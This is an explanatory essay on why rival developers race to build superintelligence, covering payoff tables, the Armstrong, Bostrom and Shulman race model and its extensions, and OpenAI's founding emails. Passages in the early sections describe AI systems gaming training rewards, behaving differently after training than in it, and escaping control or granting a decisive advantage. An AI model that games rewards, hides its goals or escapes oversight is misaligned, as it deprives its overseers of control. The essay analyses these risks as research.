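# Racing to control a superintelligence's values: why rivals compete and how commitments could stop them

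## What is at stake in a race for superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one yet. If someone did, and it acted on whatever goals its builder gave it, the builder's choice of goals could shape the future for everyone else. This gives rivals a reason to build one first. A race here means a competition to finish first in which moving faster raises the risk of catastrophe, where the AI escapes control and every party loses, including the builder.

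Suppose two developers, A and B, each want the first superintelligence to follow their own values, and each thinks the other's values are mistaken or dangerous. Either could spend another year testing its system. Both know this would make a catastrophe less likely, but it would also give the other a year to finish. If A would rather accept a somewhat higher chance of catastrophe than see B's values prevail, A skips the testing. B reasons the same way and skips it too. Neither wants a catastrophe, but both now face a higher risk of one, with the same even odds of winning as if both had tested.

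*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) modelled this situation mathematically when it was entirely hypothetical. By late 2026, AI companies were describing parts of it from experience. On 30 November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment (reported in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The same day, its competitor OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that pausing the training of its most capable models in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

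### Why control of the values is a prize

Racing to set a superintelligence's values makes sense only on three assumptions: the system is powerful enough to prevail over everyone else, it does what its builder intended, and the result lasts.

Armstrong and colleagues assume this power without arguing for it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets out the reasoning. AI systems that help with AI research could speed up the development of their own successors, and the resulting rapid progress could give one state a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on everyone else. Some analysts imagine an AI that locates a rival's missile submarines, or a missile defence that stops every missile; others doubt that any lead would go so far. Even an Anthropic post, cited in Vincent Conitzer's *Is Recursive Self-Improvement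 Safe?* (2026), predicts that slow processes such as drug trials and election calendars will continue to set the pace of most people's lives. If that is right, the winner would gain money and perhaps a military edge, but the rest of the world would have another chance to affect the outcome.

The second assumption is that alignment succeeds, meaning that the AI pursues the goals its builders intended. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways it can fail. Designers may specify the wrong objective. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a measurable stand-in for what people want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward. Trainers also see only a system's behaviour, which many different goals can produce, so a system that behaves well in training may behave differently afterwards. If alignment fails badly enough, the winner of the race is no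 better off than the loser.

Even a cooperative AI might not be guided by its builder's intentions. Conitzer imagines a system that understands the world in ways humans cannot follow, and compares its asking us for guidance to a person asking the family dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have preferences, but none that bear on the question. In such a case, the builder would have no clear intentions about the decisions that matter most. OpenAI concedes a similar point, writing that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond human understanding.

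The stakes are higher still if the winner's lead is permanent, because a loser who could recover it in ten years would have much less to fear. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays urged the United States to stay ahead of China, worried that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule endure. Rendall and colleagues find this fear reasonable, given how much such a system could do to coerce and manipulate people, but they add that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home. They also question whether a victory would be permanent, because an AI that starts out aligned may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful systems that are not.

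### Four motives for racing

A party may race to impose its own values on the future. Rendall and colleagues expect states and leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's.

A party may also race to prevent a rival's values from prevailing. This is a separate motive, since a party with modest plans for its own victory can still dread its rival's. Amodei writes, "We must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that the same reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control.

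Survival is a third motive. According to Rendall and colleagues, Aschenbrenner seemed to assume that the United States could use its lead either to intimidate Beijing into a safety regime or to disarm and overthrow the Chinese government. A Chinese official who took that seriously would have reason to race, whatever he thought of American values. A developer can also race to survive because it believes that its rivals are careless and that its own system is the least likely to kill everyone.

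Profit is another reason to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei warned of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". A company can race for profit without having any opinion about the far future.

Suppose each developer promised the loser a share of whatever a superintelligence makes possible. A developer that wants to impose its values would have less reason to race, at least if it were content to see them carried out in part of the world. So would one that dreads a rival's values, if its share let it live by its own, but the promise would do little for anyone who objects to what the rival does with the rest. A developer that fears conquest would be reassured only if it believed the promise. The promise wouldn't reduce the fear of a careless rival, because a catastrophe would leave nothing to share. Splitting the final winnings would narrow the gap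 in profit between first and second place, but it would do little to ease competition for next year's customers.

### Utility, expected utility and diminishing returns

Game theorists measure the strength of these motives with a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that an agent acts to maximise. Armstrong and colleagues give a team's own safe success the value 1 and a catastrophe the value 0. They define enmity as how far below 1 a team values a rival's safe success, so if A values B's safe success at 0.2, A's enmity towards B is 0.8. Writers on AI also use "utility function" as shorthand for the goals an AI is given, so a contest over a superintelligence's utility function is a contest over whose ranking of outcomes it will act on.

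Expected utility extends the ranking to gambles by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose that if both developers work carefully, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and each is equally likely to finish first. A then has a 45 per cent chance of its own success (worth 1), a 45 per cent chance of B's success (worth 0.2) and a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe (worth 0). A's expected utility is 0.45 + 0.09 = 0.54.

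Diminishing returns means that each further unit of resources is worth less to its owner than the one before. Suppose that all the world's resources are worth 1 to A and half of them are worth 0.7. A would then prefer a sure half to a coin toss for everything, which is worth only 0.5, and would gamble only if the chance of winning were above 70 per cent. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his hope that rivals may find it easier than expected to agree on fair outcomes, because humans have diminishing returns to resources. The guide also warns that returns may diminish less in future if, for example, resources can buy extra time to enjoy them. For some values, returns may not diminish at all, since someone who wants as many happy lives as possible would value a second galaxy as much as the first.

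### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Separate decisions tend to settle at such an equilibrium, which can be a bad outcome. Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams reaching one gradually, as each reduces its precautions a little because the others have reduced theirs.

Suppose developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or to hurry. A developer that hurries against a careful rival is certain to win, and if both make the same choice, each is equally likely to win. Only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, and the risk is 10 per cent if the winner was careful and 30 per cent if it hurried. In each cell, the first number is A's expected utility and the second is B's.

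| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.14, 0.70 |
| **A hurries** | 0.70, 0.14 | 0.42, 0.42 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. If B is careful, A gets 0.70 by hurrying and 0.54 by being careful. If B hurries, A gets 0.42 by hurrying and 0.14 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so both hurry and get 0.42, when they could have had 0.54 by both being careful. Both hurrying is the only equilibrium.

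Now raise the risk from a hasty winner to 50 per cent and leave everything else alone.

| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.10, 0.50 |
| **A hurries** | 0.50, 0.10 | 0.30, 0.30 |

The result is a trust game, in which each side does best by being careful if the other is careful and by racing if the other races. Its older name is the stag hunt, after a story that *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) retells, in which a hunter can always catch a hare alone but needs a partner to catch the more valuable stag. Mutual care and mutual racing are now both equilibria, but racing is less risky for a player who is unsure what the other will do. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) also notes this feature of stag hunts. With these numbers, A should be careful only if it is more than 83 per cent confident that B will be.

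The two games call for different remedies. Reassurance doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because A gains from haste even when it knows B will be careful. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty or a binding commitment, which is a promise that the promiser cannot break or would lose by breaking. In a trust game, believable evidence of the other side's restraint can be enough. OpenAI complains of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", which sounds like a player in a trust game, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reason to say this.

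A credible promise to share can turn the dilemma into a trust game. If the promise raises the value of the rival's victory from 0.2 to 0.6, with the risk still at 30 per cent, mutual care is worth 0.72 to each side and hurrying alone 0.70. That is barely a trust game, and A would still need to be about 88 per cent sure that B will take care before doing the same. If the promise raises the value to 0.8, the confidence required falls to 39 per cent. (These figures ignore what the winner gives up by sharing, which would only make winning less tempting.) A small share may therefore create a trust game without changing how the rivals behave.

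It is not settled which of the two games describes the real contest. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Conitzer recounts an October 2026 meeting on AI systems that design their own successors, where some participants described the decision to start that process as a prisoner's dilemma and others explicitly rejected the label.

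The answer can also depend on how far ahead the players look. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more points in every round whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn more per round than two safe ones (2 each, compared with 1), so there is no dilemma in a single round. But risk accumulates over the whole race. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Both players therefore do worse by always being unsafe if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent.

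Policy advice tends to imply a view of which game the rivals are playing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard for an international deal, and resume only if talks fail and the Chinese leadership seems determined to race regardless. This plan suits a trust game, where a player starts with restraint and races only if the other side does. Amodei also wants to slow down and coordinate with China, but he rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, in part because an authoritarian state might build AI first. That worry fits a prisoner's dilemma, where the other side takes advantage of whoever stops.

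### How haste spoils the prize

Developers who race over values make it less likely that anyone's values are carried out. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if both developers are careful, there is a 90 per cent chance that somebody's values prevail, 45 per cent for each developer. If both hurry, the chance falls to 70 per cent, or 35 for each. Each developer hurries to improve its own chances, but when both do so, each loses ten percentage points.

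Rendall and colleagues argue that building a very capable AI without regard for its safety is faster and easier than building a safe one, and a race would cut the time available for alignment, draw money and people away from safety research and discourage rivals from doing that research together. Alignment also matters more as the system becomes more powerful, because a system strong enough to overcome every competitor is presumably strong enough to overcome its builder.

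Self-interest puts some limit on how far competitors will cut safety. A team that spends nothing on safety stands to take over "a world that is worth nothing", as *Superintelligence 28* puts it, and would often do better with a smaller chance of winning something more valuable. On this view, competitors will usually take some precautions, but fewer than they would like.

Safety and speed may also conflict less than the tables assume. Miles Brundage, commenting in the same guide, suggests that customers may reward ethical companies, and that AI designed to work closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. Amodei reports a similar effect in hiring. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. If such pressures were strong enough, the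 most careful developer could also be the fastest, and there would be little conflict left to explain. But Amodei heads Anthropic, which his account flatters, and he himself calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and now wants government to help set the pace.

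## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model of an AI race

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, a developer can only be careful or hurry, but a real developer can cut its precautions by a little or a lot, may face several rivals, and has some idea, perhaps a wrong one, of who is ahead. Armstrong and colleagues allowed for all of this in their 2013 model, published by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They concluded that enmity and extra competitors usually raise the danger, as most people would expect, and, to their surprise, that the danger also grows when teams know more about who is ahead. The abstract of the 2016 journal version includes the caution "Should these results persist in more realistic models and analysis", and researchers have since built several such models.

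### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, which measures how well it can build AI. Capabilities are drawn independently, with all values between 0 and μ equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The AI succeeds with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a catastrophe.

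Suppose team A has a capability of 0.7 and chooses a safety level of 0.5, while team B has a capability of 0.6 and chooses 0.3. A scores 0.2 and B scores 0.3. The less capable team wins because it took fewer precautions, and the chance of catastrophe is 70 per cent.

The upper limit on capability, μ, sets how much capability matters compared with caution. Dropping every precaution adds at most one point to a team's score. If μ is 0.2, a lead in capability is worth at most 0.2 points, so it can't make up for a rival's full point from dropping precautions. If μ is 5, two teams usually differ in capability by more than one point, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins.

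A team's own success is worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, as before, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity measures how much a team expects to lose if a superintelligence works as intended but pursues a rival's goals. It represents conflict over values in the model and need not involve hatred. Two teams that want much the same future have an e near 0 and little reason to care which of them wins. If e is 1, a safe AI with the rival's values is as bad as an AI that has escaped control.

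Enmity can also come from sources other than values. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that it depends on both how hostile the rivals already are and how much power the technology would give the winner. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. Even bitter rivals would be unlikely to take many risks to build a new fighter jet first, they argue, because they would lose little by coming second. A high e could therefore reflect a dispute over the future of humanity, a fear of conquest or a large commercial prize. Enmity doesn't include the fear that a rival is careless, which depends on the rival's s.

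### When nobody knows who is ahead

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research when they wrote. An organisation knew what money and knowledge it had, but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

Since all the teams are in the same position, there is an equilibrium in which they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. To find it, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε.

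The team's score rises by ε, so it now beats any rival that would otherwise have finished ahead by less than ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, however many teams there are. Winning is worth s to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so each extra win is worth the difference, se. The expected gain is ε × se/μ.

The team also has an expected loss of ε/n, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and the probability that its AI causes a catastrophe has risen by ε.

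If the gain is larger than the loss, the team cuts its precautions further, and if the loss is larger, it restores some. It has no reason to move when the two are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ/(en) comes to 1 or more, every team chooses total safety. Otherwise the risk of catastrophe is 1 − μ/(en).

With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level, s, of one half, and the risk is 50 per cent. Each team has a 25 per cent chance that its own values will prevail, compared with 50 per cent if both had chosen total safety. If e falls to 0.5, s rises to 1 and the risk disappears. With five teams and e = 1, s is one fifth and the risk is 80 per cent.

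The derivation also shows why extra teams make the race more dangerous. A team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, and with five teams it wins only one time in five. Skipping precautions benefits the team as much as before but is less likely to harm it.

### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

Now suppose that each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. In equilibrium the most capable team still wins, so a team's chance of winning is the chance that all the others are weaker, (x/μ)^(n−1). Balancing gain against loss as before gives

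s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. With two teams and e = 1, a team's safety level is half its capability. Weak teams take the greatest risks, because they rarely win and so rarely face the consequences.

The overall risk depends on the winner's safety level. If μ = 1, the stronger of two teams has an average capability of two thirds. At e = 1, its average safety level is therefore one third, and the risk is 67 per cent. In general, when μ is below en − e + 1, the risk is 1 − nμ/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)].

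Lower enmity helps less here. With two teams and μ = 1, the formula still gives a risk of about one third when e is almost 0. Weaker teams are less careful, so even a team that would hardly mind losing to an equally careful rival wants to avoid losing to a weaker one, and it cuts its own precautions to stay ahead. In the later model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which adds luck to the race, teams return to full safety as enmity disappears.

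If every team's capability is public, the outcome depends on Δ, the gap between the leader and the runner-up. Suppose that the leader chooses safety s. To overtake it, the runner-up must make up the gap by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and its victory would then be worth about s − Δ to it. If it accepts defeat, it gets s(1 − e). It is indifferent when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e.

This is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to try to win. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.2, but its expected payoff from losing is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so it has nothing to gain. If e is 1, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.2.

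Averaging over all the possible gaps gives a risk of 1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] when μ is below e. When μ is larger, the formula has an extra term, (μ − e)^(n+1)/[e(n + 1)μ^n]. These are the risks of catastrophe in all three cases when μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Own capability only | Everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
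| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Why more information can raise the risk

A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities has to consider that it might be ahead, and that cutting corners could then lose it a race it would have won anyway. If it learns that it is weak, it loses most of this reason for caution. When all teams' capabilities are public, two well-matched teams also know that they are well matched, and either could decide the race by sacrificing a little safety.

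Armstrong and colleagues state in the abstract that the danger increases the more the teams know, but their results only partly support this. In every row of the table, ignorance is safest, but public information (every team's capability is known to all) is never worse than private information (each team knows only its own), and at e = 0.5 it is better. They acknowledge this exception for low enmity and low μ. They also write that private information is safer than public information at maximum enmity, but their formulas give the same risk for both whenever μ is 1 or less.

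At higher values of μ the ranking changes. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is about 3 per cent if teams know only their own capability and about 10 per cent if they know everyone's. Under private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, so all its rivals must be weak too. This becomes very unlikely as the range of capabilities widens. Under public information, the winner is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability.

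Adding teams can lower the risk. When μ is 5, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because at least one of the five is likely to be strong enough to win safely. If teams also know each other's capabilities, the same change raises the risk from 10 per cent to 22 per cent, because the top two of five teams tend to be closer in capability than two teams on their own.

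Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. They see mergers as the best way to reduce the number of teams. Splitting teams up would help only in special circumstances, and only if the new teams no longer knew how capable the others were. Researchers could also favour technical approaches that give reckless teams little advantage. Armstrong and colleagues are more hesitant about secrecy, which may reduce the risk when capability or enmity is high but can also prevent the trust that an agreement would need.

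### Testing the assumptions

Each team in the model chooses its safety level once. A real developer can change course. It might become much more careful near the end if it came to believe its current work could kill everyone, and it might also respond to its rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to choose it more often than players who were ahead. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60 to 90 per cent made no significant difference.

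These findings fit the model's prediction that weaker teams take more risks, but they are weak evidence for it. The researchers found these patterns while exploring the results, and the data did not support the hypotheses they had registered in advance. A setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risks, so nobody had to fear an opponent's recklessness. The experiment does suggest that one player's haste leads the other to hurry, which a model where teams choose only once, at the same time, cannot show. Later work, including *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), models play that unfolds over time.

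The assumption that all teams feel the same enmity is also unrealistic. An American company may not much mind losing to another American company but dread losing to a foreign government. Under public information, the leader's safety level depends on the runner-up's enmity, because the leader has to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. With a gap of 0.2, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of up to 0.2 if the runner-up's enmity is 1, and up to 0.5 if it is 0.4. A leader can therefore take more care if it makes its victory less frightening to the team behind it, whatever it thinks of that team's values.

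Hostility may also change the effect of a large gap. In the 2013 model, a wider gap always makes the race safer under public information. *Safety Not Guaranteed* supports this when rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Stafford and colleagues in which a wider gap raises the risk when hostility is high.

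Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, at which a team would prefer a catastrophe to its rival's success, as would anyone who took "Better dead than Red" literally. Setting enmity above 1 in the formulas wouldn't capture such a team's behaviour, because the team might try to cause an accident in its rival's laboratory, whereas a team in the model can cause a catastrophe only by winning.

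The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If teams run dangerous tests during the race, the loser's precautions matter too, so Emery-Xu and colleagues model overall safety as a weighted average of the two teams' safety levels. When both count equally, their formula for two uninformed teams at maximum enmity gives half the original safety level, because each team's precautions slow it as much as before but add only half as much to overall safety. With μ = 1 and no luck in the race, s falls from one half to one quarter and the risk rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

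The model assumes that all teams suffer equally from a catastrophe, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes when it adapts the model to study profit sharing. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead assume that democracies fear a disaster more than autocracies do. In their model, a democracy racing an autocracy takes fewer precautions than it would if it were racing another democracy, because its rival is less careful. They base the assumed difference between regimes on the greater care that democracies tend to take to avoid casualties in war.

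Finally, every team in the model competes with every other on the same terms. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) uses a different model, in which developers copy strategies that do well and compete only with their neighbours in a network. If all the developers are connected, the prize is close and ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the group does better with safe development once the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent. But safe development has the strategic advantage only when the risk is above 78 per cent. Between those two levels, unsafe development tends to spread although everyone would be better off without it.

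Cimpeanu and colleagues simulated networks in which a few developers had many connections and most had few, and unsafe development became much less common under almost all conditions. An uneven industry may need less regulation than the 2013 model suggests. But in these simulations, only developers who ignored safety lose their gains in a disaster, so they don't cover the case where one reckless team ruins everyone.

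### How luck changes the effect of information

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu and colleagues replace this rule with one in which a higher score only improves a team's odds. For two teams with scores k₁ and k₂, the probability that the first team wins is

e^(mk₁) / [e^(mk₁) + e^(mk₂)],

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity, and m is what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.1 gives a team a 52 per cent chance of winning if m is 1, 73 per cent if m is 10 and 99 per cent if m is 50. As m grows without limit, luck disappears and the 2013 model returns.

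Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then improves a team's odds of winning by more. Uninformed teams are still never less safe than teams that know only their own capability, as in the 2013 model. Whether public information is safer than private information depends on m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with two teams, μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. In the limit without luck, the 2013 formulas put the risk for the same values at about 49 per cent under both private and public information.

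When luck plays a large part, even the leader of a close race gains little by cutting corners, and openness also helps by showing weak teams that they are too far behind to compete. But openness shows close rivals exactly how much they could gain by cutting corners when small leads decide the outcome.

The Cold War provides an example of each effect. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of intercontinental missiles without proving their claims. American officials believed they were far behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961, when they learned the truth, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure of real capabilities might have prevented that race. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration that revealed a close contest. The United States had not prioritised its satellite programme,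 but it launched a satellite within four months.

These cases illustrate the mechanism but don't test it, because the researchers chose them to fit their categories. Neither race carried much risk that a faulty device would destroy both sides. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to AI. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American government sharply increased its spending. It later went ahead with the first test even though Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that a fusion reaction might ignite the atmosphere. If AI developers have also become more confident about which methods work, their race has become more decisive, and publishing who is ahead has become riskier.

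Secrecy may also help agreements hold. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models two countries deciding whether to stop developing superintelligence, and notes that a moratorium is stable in more cases when the countries are less certain of their relative capability. That matches the 2013 result about ignorance, although each country would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

### More competitors, and the option of building nothing

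In the 2013 model somebody always builds the AI, so no team can compare the race with a world in which nobody does. With five uninformed teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each team has a one in five chance of winning, and the winner has a one in five chance of success, so each team's expected utility is 0.04. If the teams all valued the world as it is at more than 0.04, they would all prefer that nobody built the AI.

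*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. This agrees with most of the 2013 results on the number of teams.

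They also find a critical number of firms, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI and above which they race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a firm that drops out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. A company head could therefore sincerely warn about AI and still invest billions in it.

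Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the same critical number of firms. In an industry with few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because firms spend part of them on precautions, so limiting computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also see a possible role for a cautious public project, which could encourage private firms to be more careful.

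A firm can sometimes produce this effect on its own. According to the Harris School of Public Policy article, if a firm convincingly commits itself to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The same thing happens in the 2013 model. Two uninformed teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 would normally each choose a safety level of 0.5 and expect a utility of 0.25. If team A binds itself to total safety and team B knows it, B's best response is to raise its own safety level to about 0.82, because it can now take fewer risks and still have a good chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe falls from 50 to 12 per cent. A now wins only a third of the time, but its victory is certain to be safe, so its expected utility rises to 0.33. B's rises to 0.54.

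But the promise has to be binding. Once B has settled on a safety level of 0.82, A could increase its expected utility to 0.43 by secretly cutting its own safety level to about 0.70. If B foresees this, it has no reason to choose 0.82.

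## OpenAI's founding and its promise to stop competing

Armstrong and colleagues assign a value to enmity in their model, but the model can't show whether fear that a rival would win has ever led anyone to build AI. OpenAI's founding allows a partial test, because its founders discussed their reasons in private emails. Many of these became public after Elon Musk, who helped found and fund OpenAI, sued the company. *OpenAI email archives* collects the messages filed in court and those that OpenAI published in 2024. The founders didn't write the emails for use in court, but the two sides in the lawsuit chose which ones to release, and many are partly redacted.

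### The case for beating Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", which would recruit many of the field's top 50 or so researchers and give the technology to the world through a nonprofit.

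If Altman was right that nobody could stop AI, a group that held back would only leave others to build it. But instead of competing, the group could join the leading project and try to make it safer. Altman didn't raise this possibility in the email, although OpenAI later promised something similar in its Charter.

A month later, Altman proposed keeping AI out of one company's hands by having five people govern it. They would be Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation would use AI "for the good of the world", and the five would decide what that required when it wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". By November, Altman was planning a board of himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. OpenAI would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

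Musk worried most about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, led by Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years.

Musk gave another reason years later, in a television interview that a reader quotes in a comment on the archive. He said OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder and once his close friend, didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Another reader quotes a New York Times account of an argument between the two men. Page imagined many kinds of intelligence competing, with the best winning. When Musk objected that machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life. If these accounts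 are accurate, Musk and Page disagreed about what a superintelligence should be for, as well as who should own it. The emails from 2015 and 2016 contain much more about DeepMind's power than about this disagreement.

The founders' answer was to spread AI widely. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said in March 2016 that many agents with similar capabilities could keep a single bad one in check. But the founders had already accepted a limit on openness. In January, a correspondent had warned Musk that publishing everything could increase the danger. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should share less as it came closer to building AI, because an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware might otherwise use its work to build an unsafe system. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built. Musk agreed. From then on, the plan for avoiding concentrated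 power relied on OpenAI keeping its promise to share the benefits after it had built AI.

OpenAI had to compete from its first day. Brockman hoped to enter the field as a "neutral group", but just before the launch Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's recruits. He proposed paying each recruit an extra $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI wouldn't look hopeless beside Google and Facebook, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. In its post *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) reports that the nonprofit received a total of less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

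In the 2013 model, a founder could gain by entering a race and still make the world less safe. Suppose DeepMind would otherwise have been alone. With no rival, it would choose total safety. If a second team enters, the risk of catastrophe rises from zero to 50 per cent, assuming that neither team knows its capability, μ is 1 and each team has an enmity of 1. The entrant's expected utility still rises from 0 to 0.25. If enmity is only 0.5, entry adds no risk. Musk would probably have rejected the assumption that DeepMind would be careful if left alone, since he thought Page was careless about safety.

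### Who would control OpenAI

In 2017 the founders concluded that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. That July, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should obtain "an overwhelming hardware advantage" and that, with enough money, it had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". The founders had worried about what Google would do with a decisive lead, and Sutskever now wanted OpenAI to have one. The same month, Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company in 2018 and a government project at some later date.

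The founders then had to decide who would run the for-profit company. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, reported in August that Brockman and Sutskever would consider giving Musk nearly full control for two or three years. They insisted only on an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk called this "very annoying" and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

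In September, Musk proposed that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected to have a quarter of the influence once the board grew to 12 or 16 members. OpenAI (2024) published *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to rebut his lawsuit. The post's summary quotes only the words about initial control, though the full email appears below it. The omission matters because the founders were arguing about whether Musk would really give up control later.

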